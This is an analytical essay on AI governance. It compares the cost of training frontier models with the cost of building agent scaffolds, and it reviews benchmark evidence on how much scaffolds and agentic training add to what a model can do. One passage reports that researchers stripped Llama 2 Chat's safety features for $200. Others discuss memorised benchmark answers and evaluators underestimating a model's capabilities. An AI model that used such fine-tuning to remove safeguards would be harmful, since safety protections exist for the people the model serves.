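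If the training run plays the role of fissile material, developers would have to notify the government before starting one and explain the risks. Auditors could then check how data centres were using their chips. But a small amount of later training can change a model a great deal. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with a single chip and $200. A regulator looking for enormous training runs would miss that. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns that this kind of later training, together with small models, hidden models and decentralised training, threatens any policy built around very large computing clusters.

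If model weights play the role of fissile material, governments would need to guard them. They could require strong security at the companies that hold the weights, and chips that make it harder to steal a model while it is running. They would also have to decide whether to restrict publication, because security rules won't stop the weights from spreading if their owner is free to publish them.

Writers who see no counterpart to fissile material in AI mostly want governments to regulate how AI is used. AI Frontiers cites bodies that set standards for particular industries, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero favour agreements about behaviour, such as the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restrained dangerous manoeuvres but let each side keep its ships.

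If a law permits AI models but forbids agents, regulating use has an advantage over controlling chips, training or weights. Those controls help determine who has a model, but an inspector would have to look at what the model was doing to catch an employee turning a lawful model into an agent. If the model needed agentic training first, a regulator monitoring training might notice, but only if the extra training was large enough to detect.

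## What it costs to train a model and to build an agent around it

No frontier model has public cost records as complete as the Manhattan Project's. Some developers publish how many chip-hours a model took to train, others publish almost nothing, and outside researchers estimate the rest. Even rough estimates show that training a frontier model costs far more than writing a simple scaffold. But some companies now spend heavily on post-training, so the comparison with the Manhattan Project depends on whether post-training counts as making the model or building the agent.

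### What a training run costs

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of research on language models, puts the estimated cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $50–100 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, has made a more detailed estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch started from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up the training, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour's work by one Nvidia H100 chip.

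Epoch then estimated the cost of those hours in two ways. Renting the chips at about $2 an hour would cost $490 million. Charging the run for its share of the chips' useful life, plus electricity, gave the same amount. Both methods rely on the same guess about the size of the run, so their agreement doesn't show that the guess is right, and Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

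Using Epoch AI's database, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive known training run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run that month. If Grok 4 was also the most expensive, the tenfold growth implies that GPT-4 cost about $50 million, the bottom of the range above.

There seems to be no public cost estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives only a general trend, in which training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year. Extrapolating from Grok 4's cost at that rate gives a guess of about $1.7 billion for a frontier model in mid-2026. But the same rate would have made Grok 4 about 18 times as expensive as GPT-4, and the database shows a factor of ten. Growth also isn't steady from one model to the next. Epoch AI argues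 that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers the whole company, so it doesn't show the cost of any one model.

### What the final run leaves out

These estimates cover the final run, which produces the released model. Before it, a company runs experiments, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two kinds of spending at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to final runs. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed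 on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, and Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of one of those models only very roughly.

The OpenAI figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. It also had to assume the size of the GPT-4.5 cluster and the length of the training run. Still, the same pattern appears at three companies of very different sizes.

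The Manhattan Project's $1.9 billion included the general research and the rival enrichment methods. A comparable figure for an AI model would include the experiments, which would make the estimate roughly four to ten times as high. If xAI's spending followed the same pattern, Grok 4 took roughly $2 billion to $5 billion of computing to develop, though some of those experiments will have served later models too. The 1945 figure also included wages, which the AI estimates leave out, and the full cost of factories that had produced only the first few bombs, whereas Epoch counted only the cost of the time Grok 4 used the chips. All three differences make the AI model look cheaper than it was relative to the fissile material of 1945.

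Perhaps only the leading companies have to pay for experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost, much as latecomers to the bomb could skip the rival production processes. If this is right, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from only three companies.

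### What a scaffold costs

Auto-GPT, one of the first popular scaffolds, appeared soon after GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. The user gave it a goal, and the software had the model divide the goal into smaller tasks and work through them without waiting for another prompt. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* dates Auto-GPT to 30 March and names a single creator, Toran Bruce Richards. *Auto-GPT*, an entry on the internet culture website Know Your Meme, dates the first version to 16 March and says that Richards's demonstration on 30 March made it famous. These dates show that one person could build an agent quickly, but not that the agent worked well.

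A useful scaffold can be small. A later example, *mini-swe-agent*, is free software that lets a model find and fix bugs in programs. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and according to an older description, the parts that connect it to a model and a computer add another 100. Its developers report that, with a strong model, it solves more than 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs.

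Designing a 200-line scaffold may take longer than typing it. The same team had already built a much larger scaffold, SWE-agent, in 2024, and wrote the small one to see whether one 100 times smaller would work nearly as well. By then they knew what they could leave out. Anyone can now copy the result, so a newcomer doesn't need to repeat that work.

If taken literally, "100 times smaller" implies that SWE-agent, a research project, had between 10,000 and 20,000 lines of code. A scaffold sold to thousands of customers also needs code to request permission before risky actions, keep each customer's files separate and recover from crashes. Companies that sell agents rarely publish the cost of this work, so any figure for it has to be an assumption.

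If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, a month of work costs $25,000, and a month is generous for a 200-line scaffold. A commercial team of twenty working for a year costs $6 million. Epoch's figure of $490 million for Grok 4 is almost 20,000 times the cost of the small scaffold and about 80 times the cost of the commercial one. A scaffold would have to cost $23 million, or nearly 80 years of an engineer's time, to bring the ratio down to the 21 to 1 of 1945.

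The ratio looks quite different for a cheap model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training of its R1 model, including the base model. A $25,000 scaffold still costs far less than that, but the commercial team would cost about as much as the model. A scaffold is therefore cheap relative to its model when the scaffold is minimal or the model is very expensive, but this may not hold for a polished product built on a cheap model.

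### Post-training as a separate item

DeepSeek's papers separate the costs of pre-training and post-training unusually clearly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the base model, V3, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives $294,000 for turning that base into a model that reasons through problems before answering. News reports, including one by CTV News, described $294,000 as the cost of training R1, but this leaves out the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out.

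The $294,000 includes $202,000 for R1-Zero, a forerunner that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, $10,000 for preparing examples, and $82,000 for training R1 itself. It leaves out earlier trials on a smaller model, just as the V3 figure leaves out prior research and experiments. The base model cost 19 times as much as the full $294,000, and 68 times as much as training R1 itself.

Reinforcement learning for MiniMax's M1 model cost a similar amount. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the cost as $530,000 for three weeks on 512 chips.

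Grok 4 seems to belong at the other extreme. xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used its 200,000-chip cluster to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", and that this training had included the use of tools such as web browsing. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that Grok 4 got ten times as much reinforcement learning as Grok 3. But xAI did not say what share of the training compute went to reinforcement learning. "At pretraining scale" could mean that pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal amounts of compute, or only that reinforcement learning ran on an equally large cluster. The table below uses the first reading and divides Epoch's estimate in half.

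| Model | Earlier training | Later training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $5.58 million | $0.29 million | 19 to 1 |
| Olmo 3 (32B) | about 47 days | about 9 days | 5 to 1 |
| Grok 4 | perhaps $245 million | perhaps $245 million | 1 to 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% of computing | 85% of computing | 1 to 6 |

The entry for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is probably the most honest of the four. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the days that passed on a cluster of 1,024 chips, about 56, instead of the hours of the successful runs. Post-training took about nine of those days, partly because the developers ran each stage several times to find settings that worked. Counting only the last successful run would have left out most of that effort. The developers explain that they had to find the settings by experiment because the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning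 in particular, is less developed.

Cursor, a programming software company, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor says 85 percent of the finished model's computing went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* quotes an employee who put the base model's share at roughly a quarter for the previous version.

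Cursor's 85 percent covers more than post-training in the usual sense. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first pre-trained the earlier version further on a large dataset, mostly code, to prepare it for reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. Cursor also had a reason to stress its own share, since critics had attacked it for not mentioning Kimi when it launched Composer 2. But even if it overstated this share somewhat, most of the computing came after the download. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing in total.

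### Comparing the ratios with 1945

DeepSeek's ratio of 19 to 1 is close to the Manhattan Project's 21 to 1 only by coincidence. R1's post-training mostly taught it to reason, not to carry out long tasks with tools, and another developer's accounts would have given a different ratio. The AI ratios in this section range from 20,000 to 1 down to 1 to 6, depending on the model and on what counts as building the agent. The Manhattan Project's ratio varied far less, and material cost much more than design however the spending was classified.

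Most of that range comes from whether post-training counts as part of the model or as part of building the agent. The model costs far more if the scaffold is the agent's only expense, but the gap shrinks or disappears when post-training is added to the agent's side. DeepSeek's base model cost about 17 times as much as R1's post-training and a $25,000 scaffold combined. For Grok 4, assuming an even split between pre-training and post-training, the model and the agent cost about the same, and the price of the scaffold hardly affects the comparison.

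There is a good case for counting post-training either as part of training the model or as part of building the agent. It changes the weights and needs the same chips as pre-training, and anyone who copies the finished file gets its effects for free. For someone who downloads R1, post-training is already part of the material. But a company that has only a base model, or one trained mainly to chat, might have to pay for agentic training itself. How much it would need depends on what that training adds, which can't be determined from the cost accounts. Cursor may have spent far more than the minimum because it was competing with the best coding agents on the market.

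Such a company might have more of the work left to do than a country that makes reactor fuel, which has already done about four-fifths of the enrichment work for a weapon. By Cursor's figures, the open model it downloaded accounted for only 15 percent of the computing that went into Composer 2.5. Cursor's advantage was that it could do the rest with the kind of chips other companies use for ordinary AI work, without a special plant.

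### The cost of running agents

Los Alamos paid for its designs once and could use them for every later bomb. A scaffold can also be reused at no extra cost, but each step an agent takes means paying for chips to run the model again. Running eight chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour costs about $140,000, more than five times the assumed price of the small scaffold.

Running models can cost a large company more than the final training runs did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion running its models in 2024, over three times what it spent on the final training runs of the models it released. That estimate probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Most of the $1.8 billion presumably went to people chatting rather than to agents, so it indicates the cost of running models in general.

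Agents add to that cost because, in the simplest scaffolds, the text the model has to process grows with each step. Operators can reduce the cost by caching, which means storing the work the model has already done on earlier text. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a public ranking of scaffolds and models on a small set of software faults, doesn't account for caching, so its listed costs may be higher than what an operator who uses caching would pay.

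Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity overall grew 2.6 times. This growth makes a large fleet of agents easier to run, but the fleet still needs chips for as long as it operates.

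## Tests that change the scaffold and the model separately

A cheap scaffold can still account for much of what an agent can do, so comparing costs doesn't show whether the scaffold or the model matters more. Researchers can test this more directly by running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks, then running several models in one scaffold. The more the scores depend on the scaffold, the more work is left for someone who already has a good model.

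Published scores rarely allow this comparison, because developers tend to change the scaffold and the model at the same time. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method), covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They found only two of the nine benchmarks on which anyone had already tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

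### Two models in two scaffolds

CORE-Bench Hard, one of the nine, gives an agent the code from a published scientific paper. The agent has to install whatever the code needs, run it and answer questions about the results. The Princeton team behind the leaderboard used CORE-Agent, a scaffold with instructions specific to these tasks. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, later submitted results from Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The scores below come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages. Both models are Anthropic's, from August and November 2025.

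| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Effect of changing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 points |
| Effect of changing the model | −8.9 points | +35.6 points | |

Suppose a company starts with Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent. It loses 9 points if it upgrades only the model or only the scaffold, but gains 27 if it upgrades both. The value of each upgrade depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction, so no fixed share of the improvement belongs to the model or to the scaffold.

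Some of these differences could be luck. The scores move in steps of 2.2 points, which implies 45 tasks, and Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a single run for each of the four entries. The 9-point gap is only four tasks, so Opus 4.1 may not be worse in Claude Code, but the 36-point gap is sixteen tasks, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The leaderboard also lists a corrected score of 95.5 percent for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, after the team found grading errors and checked its answers by hand. The team didn't publish a matching correction for CORE-Agent with it, so the fair comparison is between the uncorrected scores, 78 percent with Claude Code and 42 percent with CORE-Agent.

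Opus 4.5 scored even lower, 33.3 percent, in a general-purpose scaffold, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Changing among three scaffolds therefore changed its score on this benchmark by up to 44 points. Changing the model and reasoning setting within CORE-Agent made as large a difference, with the leaderboard's 24 combinations ranging from 6.7 percent for DeepSeek's R1 to 51.1 percent for Opus 4.1.

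But Opus 4.5 is an extreme case. In the wider study, Kapoor and colleagues compared their general-purpose scaffold with ones designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a set of software bugs, but usually cost more to run. On web browsing, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did better in different scaffolds.

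A scaffold can also score well because its instructions contain examples from the test. The Princeton team found this problem in a customer-service scaffold taken from the benchmark's official code, and they dropped its results. They noticed it only when they examined records of runs they had already paid for.

### Software bugs from 2023 to 2026

The longest public record concerns fixing software. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 problems from 12 real Python projects, and the best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent. According to the SWE-bench project's news list, a model using the SWE-agent scaffold solved 12.47 percent in March 2024. The two results used different models, so we can't credit the whole sixfold rise to the scaffold.

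In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold with a core of about 100 lines, scored 65 percent on the same list with Claude Sonnet 4. More elaborate scaffolds were reaching about 70 percent at the time. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures because they came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems chosen after human reviewers had removed many unclear or unfair ones. But the score had risen fivefold with a far simpler scaffold, so most of the improvement must have come from the models.

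The benchmark's makers now run every model in mini-SWE-agent so that people can compare models directly. But they warn on the SWE-bench page that results from versions 1 and 2 of this scaffold may not be comparable, because version 1 picks commands out of the model's text while version 2 has the model request them through a formal tool call. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a bigger change in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model could use, then retested the main models. Scores rose significantly, but Epoch made these changes together, so the results don't show how much the scaffold contributed.

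OpenAI gave up on the benchmark the same month. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct fixes for not using a function name the problem never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined, including models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

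Memorised answers make newer models look more capable than they are. They also hide differences between scaffolds, because a model that has memorised the fix needs little help finding it. The rise from 2 percent to more than 70 is therefore good evidence that models improved a great deal, but it doesn't reliably show how much. OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found much less memorisation. Memorisation of the older set can't explain the rise on SWE-bench Pro, where frontier models went from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*.

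### One model in two harnesses

The strongest recent evidence that scaffolds matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks.

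ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

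Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning effort. Its best run in the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best run in the Standard harness.

The difference comes mostly from memory. OpenAI had described the problem that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The model reasons privately about the game before each move, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after the move. At the next move, the model had a list of past actions and some brief notes, but not the plans that led to those actions, so it had to work out the game again. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

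OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the history with a summary when it grew too long (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter has the same two features. Neither feature gives the model a new tool or a hint about the games.

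OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation. The meaning of those tests is less clear, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The Standard harness may therefore have hindered Astra more than the Provider Adapter helped it. ARC Prize reports both results because it uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its developer's own tools for managing context.

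The two results are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the comparison changed both the model and the harness. Within the Standard harness, moving from Sol to Astra added 55 points. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter added another 37. The new model accounted for more of the gain, but without the new harness Astra would have looked much further from solving the benchmark.

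Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger effect, with a score of 99.95 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16. Strands Agents makes the harness, so its claim deserves less weight than ARC Prize's measurements.

### Comparisons that found little difference

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, reached almost the opposite conclusion about programming scaffolds. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR's estimates were too low because it used its own plain scaffolds rather than commercial products that large teams had spent years improving.

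METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared different scaffolds running the same model. METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, is little more than the basic agent loop. Its other scaffold, Triframe, has copies of the model suggest several possible actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code, both running Opus 4.5, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex, both running GPT-5.

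METR used bootstrapping to check whether any difference was real, randomly resampling its data many times and recalculating the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of these samples, which is what we'd expect if they were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, so it looked somewhat worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Earlier checks with other models had also found no major improvement.

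METR tested whether a limit on text was holding Claude Code back, but quadrupling the limit barely changed the horizon. It acknowledged that its versions of the products were rough, and that a model OpenAI had specially trained for Codex might have done better in it. The products are also designed for a user who checks in on the work, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

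Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points in Princeton's CORE-Bench test but not at all in METR's. The two tests used different tasks and compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. METR used ReAct, which leaves the model to decide what to do, and its early results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe. Princeton used CORE-Agent, which gave the model more specific directions. The most likely explanation is that a badly matched scaffold can hurt a model's performance a lot, while a sophisticated one adds little to a plain one that already works. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this explanation, since the Standard harness lacked something that Astra relied on.

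*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* supports this picture. It tested several programming harnesses with two models. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per solved task as another, which would matter a lot to an operator paying for thousands of agents. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it used. For example, one often ran out of time in idle loops.

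### Converting a scaffold into training

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, because ten more points on a mathematics test might be a larger or smaller improvement than ten more on a programming test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement.

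The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure how well a model performs without the improvement, and note how much computing went into training it.
2. Measure how well the same model performs with the improvement.
3. Estimate how much training computing an unimproved model would need to perform that well.
4. Divide the estimate from step 3 by the computing in step 1.

A result of 5 means that the improvement helps as much on that test as training with five times the computing power. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments but estimated these figures from other researchers' published results, and often could give only a minimum. Most of the improvements they studied had results above 5, and some above 20.

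| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | more than 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Training a model to use a web browser | more than 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% of original training | unchanged |
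| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% of original training | 200 times |

The LATS figure shows how the method works. LATS is a scaffold that has a model try several approaches, test the code it writes and return to the most promising attempt. GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computing as training GPT-3.5, so they put the gain at more than 10. But each problem took about 80 times as much computing to solve, which makes LATS practical for someone who wants a few hard problems solved but not for a company with millions of customers.

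These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never meant to be precise. The same method gave a gain of about 400 for LATS on a different test, but that came from a trend line through two data points. A gain on one test is also weak evidence of gains on others, whereas more training usually helps with many things. Most agent scaffolds got no figure. A model without a scaffold can't attempt tasks like playing Minecraft or running a chemistry experiment, so there is no baseline to compare with.

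The tests from 2025 and 2026 measure scores, time horizons or tokens and don't convert them into equivalent amounts of training. The CORE-Bench results suggest one reason that would be difficult. Step 3 assumes that a better-trained model scores higher in the old setup, but Opus 4.5 did no better than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent. Extrapolating from that result would suggest that no amount of training could match a switch to Claude Code.

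### Whether better models need less scaffolding

If scaffolds matter less as models improve, the argument that a model's holder is close to having an agent gets stronger every year. The programming results mostly fit this pattern. In July 2025, an elaborate scaffold beat a 100-line one by only about five points, and METR found no benefit from commercial scaffolds for the models it tested. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning with somewhat newer models, compared with the original gains.

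The other results show the opposite trend. On CORE-Bench, switching to Claude Code added about 13 points for Sonnet 4, 18 for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 for Opus 4.5 over each model's best score with CORE-Agent. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra, although the two tests used different sets of games. Sol's score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by less than 60 percent, so the direction of the trend depends on whether we measure gains in points or as ratios.

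Models seem to need scaffolds less and less to divide up their work or prescribe each step. Newer models do this themselves, and instructions meant for weaker models may even hinder them. They still need memory, suitable tools and a format that resembles the one they trained with. A better model can make fuller use of these, so its performance suffers more without them.

### Who can build a good one

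The Princeton researchers are experts at testing agents, yet their scaffold, CORE-Agent, hid nearly half of what Opus 4.5 could do on CORE-Bench. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they say they aren't sure why. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have become a hindrance, which anyone could easily fix. Or Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. In that case, an outsider could copy Claude Code exactly and still not get the same result from a different model, because the tuning is in the weights.

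The team thinks this gives model developers a lasting advantage, because they can train a model to suit their own scaffold while everyone else has to adjust to each new release. Developers of closed models can also keep useful parts of the system to themselves. For example, OpenAI hides the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so customers can reuse it only through OpenAI's service. Someone running an open-weight model can save everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

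But developers who lack this expertise can soon get it. OpenAI published the two settings that had tripled Sol's score and told other developers to use them. Johan Land, working alone, built a system on top of existing models for ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series. Astra can do some of the work itself. In a third harness that let it run code, it wrote its own maze solver and a program that checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The argument's second premise, that a scaffold is easy to build and the knowledge is public, is therefore well supported for a competent agent but weaker for the best agent a given model could support.

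That difference matters when judging how dangerous a model is. An evaluator who had tested Opus 4.5 only in CORE-Agent would have rated it no better than the model before it. Less than two weeks after the Princeton team published that score, the same weights scored nearly twice as high. Davidson and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that developers leave a "safety buffer" for this reason, by introducing protections before a model's measured abilities reach the level they consider hazardous.

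## Experiments that train models to act as agents

Users of Auto-GPT in 2023 found that it could divide a goal into tasks but often repeated the same step or lost track of what it had already done. Later models did far better in simpler scaffolds, so most of the improvement must have come from the weights. This does not explain how the models acquired the ability to act as agents.

One explanation is general capability. Small errors add up over a long task, so a model that gets each step right slightly more often can finish many more long tasks. If every step has to be right and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, a 50-step task succeeds about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Real agents can fix some mistakes, but steady progress at predicting text could still make it seem that models had suddenly become capable agents.

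The other explanation is that models became good at long tasks through agentic training, in which developers had them practise such tasks and rewarded success.

A developer could withhold the ability to act as an agent by leaving out agentic training only if the ability comes from that training rather than from general capability. Developers improved general capability and added agentic training over the same years, so comparing released models can't separate their effects. Experiments on open-weight models can partly separate them.

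### How agentic training works

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes one training run in unusual detail. Together AI, a cloud computing company, and a team called Agentica started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. The training went as follows:

1. They collected about 4,500 real software problems whose solutions a computer could check, leaving out projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified.
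2. In each round, the model attempted 64 problems eight times each, in 512 isolated copies of the software. It had four tools, which let it run commands, search, edit files and declare the work finished.
3. An attempt scored 1 if the altered program passed a set of tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Partial solutions earned nothing.
4. The training software compared attempts at the same problem and adjusted the weights to make the choices in the better ones more likely.
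5. They repeated this for 200 rounds.

In step 4, the software subtracts the average score of the other seven attempts from each attempt's score. If two of the eight succeed, each success counts for 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure for 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. If all eight fail, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and it can make those rare successes common. In Together AI's experiments with two other collections of tasks, the model often failed every attempt, and training improved it little.

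Rewarding an attempt because its final result is correct can also reinforce useless actions. The model might fix the bug in its first ten steps, fail to notice, and edit unrelated files until it runs out of time. The team therefore ignored attempts that ended by hitting a limit, so the model earned a reward only when it had deliberately submitted its work.

### What the open experiments found

DeepSWE's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 to 42 percent. The final run took six days on 64 H100 chips, or 9,216 H100-hours. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost about $18,000.

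The full cost was higher than $18,000. That figure leaves out the runs on other task collections, a separate cluster of ordinary processors that ran the software being repaired, and runs that started from four versions of Qwen3-32B already trained to imitate Anthropic's models. None of those four improved after 100 rounds. But the team published its data, code and training records, so a newcomer can skip much of the trial and error.

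The model learned some general habits as well as how to fix particular bugs. It began looking for a project's existing tests and checking unusual inputs, though neither was part of the reward. It also wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning when working out the cause of a bug, but only 100 to 200 when running a simple search. Together AI presents these observations as anecdotes.

A model can also learn by imitating records of successful agents. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced what it describes as the first training environment for software agents. It contained 2,438 tasks, and training on it raised scores by up to 19 percentage points. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists several later models beside its own. The four below started from the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B family, and the three trained ones learned by imitation.

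| Model | Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no further training | OpenHands | 6.2% |
| SWE-Gym-32B | OpenHands | 20.6% |
| Skywork-SWE-32B | OpenHands | 38.0% |
| SWE-Master-32B-SFT | R2E-Gym | 57.8% |

The first three rows are the most useful because the score rose sixfold while the scaffold stayed the same. However, the scaffold labels may not be fully reliable, since the same list puts DeepSWE in OpenHands but Together AI reports testing it in R2E-Gym. Together AI also notes that several earlier open agents learned from demonstrations by stronger proprietary models, so some of their skill came from a model that already had it.

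*SWE-RL* (2025) shows how hard it would be to define agentic training in a law. It gave a model a description of a problem and the relevant code, then rewarded the model according to how closely its fix resembled a human programmer's. This reward requires no tests or tools. The paper reports that the model also became better at reasoning in general. This training teaches part of what a software agent needs, but a ban on rewarding models for using tools would not cover it.

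All of these experiments began with models that had already had some post-training. Qwen3-32B, for example, could already reason through a problem before answering, and DeepSWE's developers saw little improvement when they turned that ability off. Earlier post-training may account for much of the model's starting score of 23 percent.

### Agents without post-training

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six open base models, which have only been through pre-training, without changing their weights. A base model only continues text, so they presented each task as an unfinished log of an agent at work, with the first three steps written by a post-trained model. The base model then wrote the next thought and command, and the scaffold ran the command and added the result to the log, repeating this for up to 30 steps. If the base model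 tried to finish without editing anything, or kept repeating itself, the scaffold gave it one hint.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 4 to 39 percent. The two best base models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, solved 34 to 39 percent of the tasks in each of two scaffolds. This was close to the 42 percent reached by DeepSWE, a specially trained agent from the year before. The two models also completed some tasks on two other benchmarks, one set in a computer terminal and the other involving research across many documents.

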